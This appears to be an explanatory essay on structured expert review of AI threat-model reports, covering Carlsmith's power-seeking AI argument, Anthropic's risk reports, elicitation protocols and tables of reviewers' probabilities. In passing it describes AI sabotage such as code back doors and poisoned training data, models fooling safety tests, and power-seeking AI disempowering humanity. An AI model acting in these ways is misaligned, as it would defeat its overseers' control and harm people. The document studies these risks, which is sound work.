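# Structured expert review of threat-model reports, with reviewers giving their own probabilities

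## What is a threat-model report, and what is a review of one meant to achieve?

A threat-model report is a long document in which an author explains how a specific catastrophe could happen and judges how likely it is. Recent reports mostly concern artificial intelligence, such as an AI system escaping human control or a small group building a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Independent researchers write these reports, and since 2025 the AI company Anthropic has also written them, under the name "risk reports", to assess the danger from its own models. In a review, other people who know the subject read the report and object to parts of it. Reviews range from a few emailed comments to a procedure with chosen reviewers and a common list of questions, in which each reviewer may have to give their own probability for the catastrophe.

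A threat-model report needs a defined catastrophe, a chain of steps that leads to it, evidence about each step, and a conclusion about likelihood. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call the first half of this work scenario building and the second half risk estimation, and argue that neither is much use alone. Estimates without scenarios give a patchy picture of the danger, and scenarios without estimates cannot help anyone weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it. (They keep the term "threat modeling" mostly for cases with an adversary who means harm. The usage here is wider, and takes in accidents.)

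The definition matters because a probability means little until readers know which outcome it refers to. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He meant the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. One of his reviewers thought the report was clearer than almost anything else on the subject, but still could not tell which futures would count as such a catastrophe. This was part of why the reviewer found it hard to give a probability.

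Other reports state their conclusions in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a chapter on sabotage, in which an AI model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The chapter first presents evidence on whether tests show dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6, whether the model could fool those tests, and how reliably it can carry out long tasks. It then works through eight pathways, including hidden back doors in code and poisoned training data for future models, and concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the report's conclusion is "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

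### How the steps of a chain multiply

An invented example shows the arithmetic. An engineer wants to know whether a dam above a town will collapse within fifty years, and writes down three steps:

1. A great storm fills the reservoir to the brim: 40%.
2. The spillway gates jam, given that the storm has come: 25%.
3. The wall gives way, given the storm and the jammed gates: 30%.

The second and third figures are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. To get the chance that all three steps occur, the engineer multiplies:

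P(storm) × P(jam, given storm) × P(breach, given storm and jam) = 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3%.

Each of the three figures is a premise probability, and the 3% is the overall probability. The word "given" matters because the gates are more likely to jam in a great storm, which brings driftwood and power cuts, than on an ordinary day, when they might jam one time in a hundred. An engineer who forgot this and wrote 1% at the second step would get an overall probability of 0.12%, which is 25 times too low. Carlsmith warns of the same mistake in long arguments about AI, where people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already come true.

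The product also covers one route only. An earthquake could bring the dam down in fine weather, so 3% is a floor for collapse from any cause. (Carlsmith treated his own 5% as a floor too, and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his six steps.)

Suppose a second engineer assesses the same dam and writes 10%, 60% and 50%. The product is again 3%, but the two engineers disagree about every step. The second thinks great storms are rare and the gates are bad, and would presumably start with the gates. A town council that saw only the totals would think the engineers agreed, which is the main reason to ask a reviewer about each step as well as the conclusion.

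### Why these reports are hard to check

The dam engineer has river records and can look up how often gates of that make have stuck, but there is no such record for the loss of human control over AI, because it has never happened. Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either, because the date Carlsmith chose, 2070, is still more than forty years away. He chose it partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified.

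Data are scarce and tend to be indirect. Touzet and colleagues list the obstacles: there is little history to draw on, outside researchers lack access to the models, and developers cannot fully explain how training has shaped their own systems. Most published measurements are scores on tests of what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability is a source of risk and therefore an input to a risk estimate, but a test score does not measure how likely a harm is or how bad it would be. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report expressed less confidence in its assessment of one internal model than earlier reports had, because the company's most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability.

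The probabilities vary widely because so little constrains them. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. He admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

Authors may also have a stake in the answer. A company that writes a risk report is judging products it sells and usually wants to keep selling. GovAI, a research institute on AI policy, welcomed the reports in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. An independent author may lean the other way. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talked to most about the subject were mostly already worried about it, and that he was too, having chosen to work on it. But a reviewer cannot tell which way to correct just from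 knowing that an author has a stake, because developers may not always guess low and worried researchers may not always guess high. One reader of Carlsmith's draft thought that people who feared AI tended to publish low figures so as not to sound alarmist.

A report can also be so long and broad that few people could review all of it. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers AI misbehaviour, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

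### Two choices that are easy to confuse

The organiser of a review has to decide whether to structure it and whether to ask reviewers for their own probabilities. In a structured review, chosen people answer the same questions under set rules. In an ad hoc review, comments come from whoever the author asks or whoever volunteers, with no common questions. All four combinations exist, though people often assume that structured reviews collect probabilities and ad hoc reviews collect only prose.

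Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* online in 2021 and invited feedback, which is the loosest kind of review. One commenter objected that a 5% estimate means being 95% confident that no such catastrophe will happen, which seemed far too confident, and distrusted the method of multiplying many steps. Another could not think of any great insight that had come from a six-step argument with numbers attached. A third replied that good forecasters often break questions down this way. Carlsmith asked for more specific disagreements with the probabilities he had given his premises. The exchange is a good one, but a reader learns very little from it about what the commenters thought of any particular step.

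Reviewers can also give probabilities without a structured process. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, did so without a questionnaire when he summarised Carlsmith's report for the Alignment Newsletter (2021). He put his own numbers into the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided that his probability for the fourth step was too low and raised his overall estimate to about 4%.

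Anthropic has chosen structured review without probabilities for its risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires an outside reviewer to address whether the report contains enough information, how strong the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and why, and what would reduce the risk further. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. None of the required topics calls for a number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used several of them as headings in May 2026 when it reviewed the chapter on automated research in the February report.

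When Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report, it gave every reviewer the same form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and asked for a rough probability in answer to some of the questions. It explained that it preferred even rough numbers to words such as "plausible" or "unlikely".

| | Reviewers give no probabilities | Reviewers give probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc review | Forum comments on Carlsmith's draft | Rohin Shah's own estimate in the Alignment Newsletter |
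| Structured review | METR on Anthropic's automated-research chapter | Open Philanthropy's form for reviewers of Carlsmith's report |

The distinction affects what we can learn from comparing reviews. Suppose Open Philanthropy's reviewers produced sharper objections than the forum did. The reason might be the common questions, the demand for numbers, or the choice of better reviewers. Several things differ between opposite corners of the table, so comparing them can't show which one helped.

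The verdicts above illustrate the case for numbers, since two people can agree on "very low" when one means one in a hundred and the other means one in a million. But a number can look more exact than the claim behind it. Open Philanthropy conceded this on the form, describing the claims as "imprecisely operationalized", meaning that the wording did not fix exactly what would make them true. Two reviewers who write 10% and 30% may disagree about the world, or may just have read the claim differently.

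When reviewers give probabilities, someone has to judge whose to trust. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them occur. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions, so a single forecast about one catastrophe can't show whether a reviewer is well calibrated. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

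A superforecaster is someone a forecasting organisation has selected for an unusually accurate record on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Open Philanthropy later paid for a group of superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report as well. They have a measured forecasting record, which most subject experts lack. It is unclear whether accuracy on questions such as next year's elections carries over to forecasts about 2070, and nobody has a track record at that distance.

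### What a review can change

A review can change a report's text, its stated conclusion, or the decision that rests on that conclusion. One of these changes without the others more often than one would expect, so anyone claiming that a review "worked" needs to specify which of them changed.

The text of the report is the easiest thing for a review to change. Open Philanthropy told its reviewers that it would pass their answers to Carlsmith to improve the next version of the report. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) says that the company made further edits in response to its reviewers. Those edits were meant to describe the existing situation more clearly, which is useful, but they added no new safeguards, so the models ran under the same protections as before.

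A conclusion can stand even when a review finds serious fault with the argument for it. METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research, but agreed with the rating because of other evidence. Conclusions also change for reasons unrelated to review. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and according to Axios the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. So a change after a review is weak evidence that the review caused it, unless the author says it did or someone recorded the author's view beforehand.

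Most people outside the field would care about the decision, which can stay the same when the conclusion changes. If the town will rebuild its dam only when the risk passes 5%, a reviewer who moves the engineer's estimate from 3% to 4% doesn't affect the decision, but one who moves it to 6% does. A reviewer might also change what the town does without changing the estimate, for example by persuading it to clear driftwood from the gates.

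Timing and authority also limit how much a reviewer can influence a decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. The policy requires a full outside review when a report covers models above a high capability threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also call for an outside review of all or part of any risk report, though that review may stay private. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of when it goes to the company's board, which can be after the two executives have approved it. The company asks for their public comments within 30 days and says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board's own. METR's review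 appeared about three months after the report, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

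## How is a structured review with reviewer probabilities run, step by step?

Organisers of a structured review can borrow most of their procedure from elicitation, the practice of getting people's judgements in numerical form while limiting known biases. The closest model is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which researchers developed after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes each step in enough detail for a newcomer to follow. The guide is meant for estimating unknown quantities, such as the number of starfish on a reef, rather than for reviewing a report, so a review needs two extra steps. The organiser has to draw the questions from the author's argument at the start and publish the author's reply at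 the end.

### Writing the questions

If the dam engineer has written that the spillway gates "could well jam" in a great storm, the organiser could ask instead: "Suppose a storm fills the reservoir to the brim before the end of 2076. What is the probability that at least one spillway gate fails to open within an hour of the operator's command?" This version has a date, a condition and an event that someone could observe. A question's writer can easily miss a second meaning, so Hemming and colleagues want at least two subject experts, ideally from outside the panel, to read the drafts.

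SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, had a harder version of this problem when it asked security specialists how much AI models might help criminals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the wording. Each specialist supposes that a particular test problem is the hardest coding task an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten, then estimates the chance that a crime group with full access to that model could write a certain kind of malware. When the specialists estimate one stage of an attack, they assume that the previous stage succeeded, so that the answers can be multiplied.

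The organiser also has to decide how finely to divide the argument. "The gates jam" could become separate questions about the power supply, the motors and driftwood. Murray and colleagues see advantages in both splitting a question and keeping it whole. Small questions are easier to answer, and the answers show where the danger comes from. But any list of causes will miss some, which an experienced engineer may allow for in a single overall judgement. Reviewers may also picture different mechanisms behind each small question, so the product of their answers may not match a scenario that any of them believes in. Long lists of questions also tire reviewers, and Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 in a day of face-to-face work.

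### Choosing the reviewers

Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, though they note that groups improve little beyond 6 to 12 people. They look for variety in age, background, education and specialism, as a rough proxy for variety in how people think. For a report on an AI catastrophe, the obvious addition is variety of prior opinion, because the people Carlsmith talked to most were already worried.

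Eminence is a poor guide to choosing reviewers. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that studies have typically found no correlation between how well people judge under uncertainty and their years of experience, self-rating or recommendations from colleagues. Experts do well where a task is regular and feedback comes quickly, as in chess or weather forecasting. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe decades away meets neither condition. The IDEA criterion is therefore only that participants should be able to understand the questions.

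Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe a trial about the Great Barrier Reef. They asked participants to nominate three recognised experts and three people whom nobody would call experts but who might have some insight. They emailed 305 people and ended up with 76, whom they divided at random into eight groups. SaferAI approached 43 security specialists and recruited nine. Refusals on that scale could bias a panel on AI risk towards people who are already worried, if those who think a report is silly are the most likely to decline.

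### Private answers first

The reviewers then answer separately. They may read anything and talk to anyone outside the panel, but not to each other. This guards against anchoring, in which people adjust too little from the first number they see.

The author's own probabilities are an extra anchor for reviewers, because they appear in the report. The simplest remedy is to send reviewers a copy with those figures blanked out. Rohin Shah avoided this anchor when he assessed Carlsmith's report. It is less clear whether to withhold background data. Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold it until experts have given their first answers, because people anchor even on irrelevant numbers, but SaferAI gave its specialists past attack rates and similar cases from the start.

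IDEA participants answer four questions about each quantity, in a fixed order. Here a reviewer answers them for the second premise about the dam, which the organiser has reworded as a question about frequency: "Imagine 100 dams with gates of this make and age, each with a reservoir that a great storm has filled to the brim. At how many do the gates jam?"

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number? **10**
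2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number? **55**
3. Realistically, what is your best estimate? **25**
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and your highest? **60%**

Reviewers give the extremes first because a person who starts with a best estimate tends to stay close to it and give too narrow a range. Finding the extremes first makes them think about how the gates might do much better or much worse than expected. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage the useless answers 0 and 100. If a reviewer gives 60% as the fourth answer to many such questions, about six in ten of the ranges should contain the truth. Hemming and colleagues usually restrict that answer to between 50% and 100%, because an answer of 40% means that the truth probably lies outside the range the reviewer just gave, which people rarely believe.

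A threat-model report seldom includes a hundred comparable cases. For the probability of a single event, the protocol drops the fourth question and keeps the other three, because confidence in a probability is a probability about a probability, and people struggle to give one. SaferAI kept all four questions even for probabilities. The fourth answer then seems impossible to check, since the event either happens or does not, and nobody observes its "true" probability. Hanea and Hemming acknowledge the problem in *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*: "If probabilities are relative frequencies, we're fine, otherwise we're in trouble".

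### Feedback, discussion and second answers

The organiser next shows everyone the full set of answers, with code names in place of real ones. Where reviewers have chosen their own confidence levels, the ranges are not comparable until the organiser stretches or shrinks them to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If B is the best estimate, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the reviewer's confidence and S the common level, then:

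new lowest = B − (B − L) × S/C

new highest = B + (U − B) × S/C

For the gates, with S at 80%, the lowest value becomes 25 − 15 × 80/60 = 5 and the highest becomes 25 + 30 × 80/60 = 65. Reviewers choose their own confidence level, even though the organiser rescales it, because people who did so in an earlier experiment were less overconfident. Any reviewer who thinks that 5 to 65 misrepresents their view can change the range in the second round.

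The reviewers then discuss their answers. Wintle and colleagues describe groups in which people copy whoever spoke first, hide a dissenting view to protect their reputation, or defer to a confident speaker who knows no more than they do. Groups also prefer to talk about what everyone already knows, so a fact that only one member has may never come up. The facilitator should counter these problems by picking out answers that are far apart and asking what could make the true figure high or low. The discussion is meant to bring out people's evidence and show whether they read the question differently, and they don't have to agree at the end.

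In an example from Hemming and colleagues, six participants estimated the average density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, at one reef. Five gave 0.50 or less. The sixth, code-named LouLou, gave a figure so much higher that it raised the group's mean to 10.16. After the discussion, LouLou and two others revised their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32. Divers later found 0.14. An outlier like this may come from a slip or from knowledge the others lack, so the protocol's designers want the group to discuss it before anyone deletes it.

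Reviewers then answer again, alone and still under their code names, so a junior reviewer who kept quiet while a well-known one spoke can still write down what they think.

### Pooling and publishing

Organisers using IDEA usually average the reviewers' lowest, best and highest answers separately, though there are other ways to pool them. They leave out anyone who dropped out after the first round. They publish each reviewer's second-round answers next to the averages so that readers can see how much the reviewers still disagree. Reviewers may agree to have their names and credentials published in a list that does not link them to their answers. On a panel of nine, though, readers may be able to work out who gave some of the answers from the written reasons.

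To make the author's reply more useful, the organiser can record the author's own probability for each premise before the author sees any of the reviewers' answers. The author can then go through the premises one by one, either revising the probability or explaining why the reviewers' answers didn't change it.

### Three older procedures

IDEA takes parts from other methods, and an organiser could use one of those instead. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares them for healthcare decision-makers.

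The **Delphi method** also works in rounds of private answers, but participants never talk to each other. After each round they see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. In the classic version, this continues until they more or less agree. Agreement has no settled definition, and researchers have used thresholds from 51% to 80% of respondents. Keeping participants apart protects them from loud colleagues, but makes it harder for them to discover that they have interpreted a question differently.

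In **Cooke's method**, participants first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. The organiser scores each person on how often their ranges contain the truth and how narrow those ranges are, and gives better scorers more weight in the average. One team seeking forecasts of antibiotic resistance used ten test questions about resistance rates in past years. For AI catastrophes, the method would let readers decide whose numbers to trust based on evidence rather than reputation, but suitable test questions are hard to find. An organiser could ask about next year's AI incidents or test scores, but a good record on those may not carry over to questions about losing control of AI. When the answers are probabilities, Hanea and Hemming say a fair test needs hundreds of similar questions.

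The **Sheffield framework** produces a single probability distribution that the whole group accepts. Each person first gives private judgements, and then a trained facilitator leads a discussion, usually in one room. If people still differ, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. A European Union panel used this method for the *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, on the plant bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa*. Each expert gave a range they were 98% sure contained the true value, then a middle value, then a narrower range with a 50% chance of containing it. The group agreed on the wide range before discussing the other values, and the panel fitted a smooth curve to the agreed figures.

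| | Contact between participants | Test of participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Summaries of answers only | None | Answers after several rounds, ideally close together |
| Cooke | None needed | Questions with known answers | Average weighted by test score |
| Sheffield | Led discussion, usually face to face | None | One distribution the group accepts |
| IDEA | Answers under code names, then led discussion | Optional | Average of separate second answers |

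Soares and colleagues suggest group consensus where evidence is scarce, because experts can draw on each other's knowledge. They advise against it where the aim is to decide what research to commission, because seeking agreement can hide real differences. Both conditions apply to a report on the loss of control over AI. IDEA looks like the better choice for reviewing one, since reviewers can discuss the report and the reader still sees where they disagree.

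### SaferAI's nine specialists

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of IDEA applied to an AI threat model. SaferAI modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and had its nine specialists estimate the factors in one model, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. That model had ten factors, including the number of criminals, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at several stages, and the damage. The specialists estimated each factor separately for five levels of AI ability, each represented by one test problem, so each person made 50 estimates. Every estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason, which meant 200 numbers per specialist in each round. There were two rounds, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. To reduce the load, SaferAI had already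 left out factors whose probability was 85% or higher without AI.

Some answers seem to reflect fatigue. One specialist gave an estimate that was a third of the level without AI, which implies that AI would hinder criminals. Murray and colleagues suspect that the specialist had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability. The team also checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as perhaps they should if they know that colleagues disagree. On a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match), the nine specialists scored between 0.08 and 0.8. A low score does not prove overconfidence, because a specialist who disagrees with the group can be right and have good reason to feel sure.

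The specialists disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew with the level of AI ability. They disagreed less about probabilities, though that may only be because a probability cannot exceed 1. A reader who doubts the total can look up which factors the specialists disagreed about.

SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice a bad number. The team asked a security expert to review twelve probabilities for attacks without AI, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. Murray and colleagues report that the expert objected to all three. One expert and three planted errors don't prove much, but any organiser could repeat the check with little effort.

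The human procedure was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented specialists. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The invented specialists also agreed with each other more than the real ones did, as one might expect when one model plays all of them.

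### A Delphi study with 272 experts

While SaferAI examined one scenario in depth, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered 24 kinds of AI risk with 272 experts. The experts took part in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. In each round, they gave ratings and reasons, saw those of their peers and could revise their earlier answers. They divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to late 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical precautions. In the first case, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

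The experts in this study were not reviewing a report and had no chain of steps to assess, so a reader who finds 21.5% too high can consult their comments but cannot trace the figure to a premise. The study is more useful as evidence that researchers can run a Delphi with a large panel, and as a warning about definitions.

### How wording can spoil the numbers

"Catastrophic" in the 272-expert study meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so an expert thinking about money could reasonably give a high probability without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one type of harm, and that small changes to the thresholds could move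 a risk across the 10% line. A loss of $50 billion also fits neither of the top two levels, because "severe" financial harm stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

The categories overlap as well. An AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the two probabilities would count the same risk twice. The researchers also had no suitable scale for harm to AI systems themselves, so they told experts to adapt the one for human rights. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than any view of the risk.

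The answer format can affect the probabilities reviewers give. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the survey asked for the chance as "1 in X" and gave examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An organiser who changes the format between rounds or panels could mistake its effect for a real difference in opinion.

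The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts for forecasts about AI. In 2025 the panelists read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Nobody can measure objectively which scenario fits best, so the institute planned to let the panel decide when the time came. It asked each panelist to predict what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as experts giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

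The share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that most of them will choose it. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress by 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid. That panelist would answer 23% but see no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. That panelist could answer either 23%, the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, or 0%, the most likely share. Readers can't tell from the published number which of these the panelists had in mind. Election forecasters routinely distinguish expected vote share from the probability of winning, because a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. After critics pointed out the mistake, the institute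 corrected its report in December 2025 to describe 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

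## What happened when Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI was reviewed this way?

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report had to judge an argument somebody else had written, unlike SaferAI's specialists and the 272 Delphi experts. Open Philanthropy sent its form to researchers and academics starting in 2021, and twelve of their reviews are public. In 2022, 21 superforecasters answered nearly the same questions. Carlsmith published both groups' probabilities, with most of the written reasons and many of his own replies.

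### The six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". In April 2021 he gave the six premises of his argument these probabilities, each conditional on the ones before:

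1. Timelines: by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. 65%
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them. 80%
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use. 40%
4. High-impact failures: some APS systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. 65%
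5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. 40%
6. Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. 95%

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He gave reasons for most of the figures. He left a 20% chance that incentives to build planning systems would be weak, because collections of specialised systems that don't plan might do the same work. He doubted the fourth premise partly because he expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert people in time. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humans losing control. He admitted that he had not thought much about the sixth.

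The report does not argue for its first premise, which makes that premise odd to review. Carlsmith based his 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other work at Open Philanthropy, and told readers to use their own number if they disagreed. Several reviewers did, and the differences greatly affected their overall probabilities.

### The form

Open Philanthropy's form has twenty questions, and reviewers answer seven of them with a probability. They first say whether the project makes sense, then summarise the argument in their own words so that the author can see whether they have understood it. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote a summary of more than a page. Carlsmith accepted it but noted that it described planning more specifically than he had meant to. The two were still trying to resolve that difference long after the review was finished.

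The form then goes through the report part by part, summarising Carlsmith's case and asking whether the reviewer finds it persuasive. It states each premise in full and leaves room for a percentage. A footnote explains the percentages in terms of bets: if you think an event is less than 10% likely, you would rather win a prize if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if the event happens. Near the end, the form lists Carlsmith's six figures, asks whether any look unreasonable, and only then asks for the reviewer's overall probability. The last two questions ask for permission to publish the answers and the reviewer's name.

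The review left out several parts of the IDEA protocol. Reviewers gave one number per premise, without a range, there was no second round, and nobody hid Carlsmith's own figures from them. Of the eleven reviewers who answered the incentives question separately, four gave 80%, the same as Carlsmith. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the earliest reviewers, matched him on three premises in a row. These reviewers may have reached the same numbers on their own, since 80% is a popular round number, but anchoring on his figures would produce the same matches.

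Open Philanthropy had used similar forms before, including one for reviewers of a report on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. That report put the chance of AGI by 2036 at between 1% and 17%, with a central estimate of about 7%, and Open Philanthropy asked reviewers whether some other range would be more appropriate. One reviewer replied that 7% was probably as reasonable as any single figure, but objected to using a single figure at all. The reviewer pointed out that we give heads a 50% chance both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin we know nothing about, but might want to bet on them differently. If Open Philanthropy had collected only numbers, this reviewer would have seemed to support the estimate. The report's author answered that comparing rules for such bets would take a much more ambitious study,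 setting out the possible actions and what each would be worth.

A later form, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, was about how quickly AI would go from automating a small share of mental work to automating all of it. Its questions covered how and why reviewers' views differed from the report's conclusions. One reviewer thought progress could well be much faster than in the report's model, because a clever new technique might lead to full automation within a few years. The same reviewer graded each criticism as high, medium or low severity. Unlike Carlsmith's form, neither this form nor the earlier one had reviewers give a probability for each step of an argument.

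### Twelve reviews

All figures are percentages, and the columns follow the order of the premises.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | 95 | >77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
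| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith (2021)* | *65* | *80* | *40* | *65* | *40* | *95* | *5* |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous academic | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
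| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. Seven reviewers came out below Carlsmith's 5% and five above it.

The twelve reviewers are not a representative sample of any larger group. Four of them (Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace) are philosophers. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but did not want it published in this form. Garfinkel and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had commented on the project at an earlier stage, so they were partly reviewing a text they had helped to improve.

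### What the numbers add to the prose

David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both ended at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, and a 95% chance of a trillion-dollar failure if people built them and alignment proved hard. The engineer put those chances at 90% and 10%, expecting warning shots and the reaction to them to prevent a failure that large.

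These two should respond very differently to news. Suppose both became certain that APS systems were possible and affordable, and changed nothing else. Wallace's total would rise from about 2% to 17%, and the engineer's from 2.3% to 2.5%. Rapid progress in AI since 2021 therefore ought to have worried Wallace a good deal and the engineer hardly at all. (This is a little too neat. Wallace's later answers assume only that the systems arrive at some point before 2070, and an early arrival might well change those answers too.)

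A reviewer's written account of a disagreement can also differ from what their probabilities show. Aschenbrenner wrote on Open Philanthropy's form that his two main disagreements were about correction, meaning how easily people could stop misbehaving systems, and about whether losing control would be a catastrophe. He gave half of Carlsmith's probability for disempowerment and about half for catastrophe. But his probability for timelines was 25%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, which lowers his total by a factor of 2.6, more than either of the disagreements he named. An author who saw only his written comments would probably have revised the sections on correction or catastrophe before the one on timelines.

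In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report as clear and well-reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but called 5% "much too low". Many people whose own estimate was 10% would say the same, but his was more than 77%. He also replaced the report's six steps with three: 85% for timelines, 95% for something like alignment difficulty, and 95% for catastrophe given the other two. That was probably the honest way to state his view, but it means that his probabilities for incentives, failures or disempowerment can't be compared with the other reviewers'.

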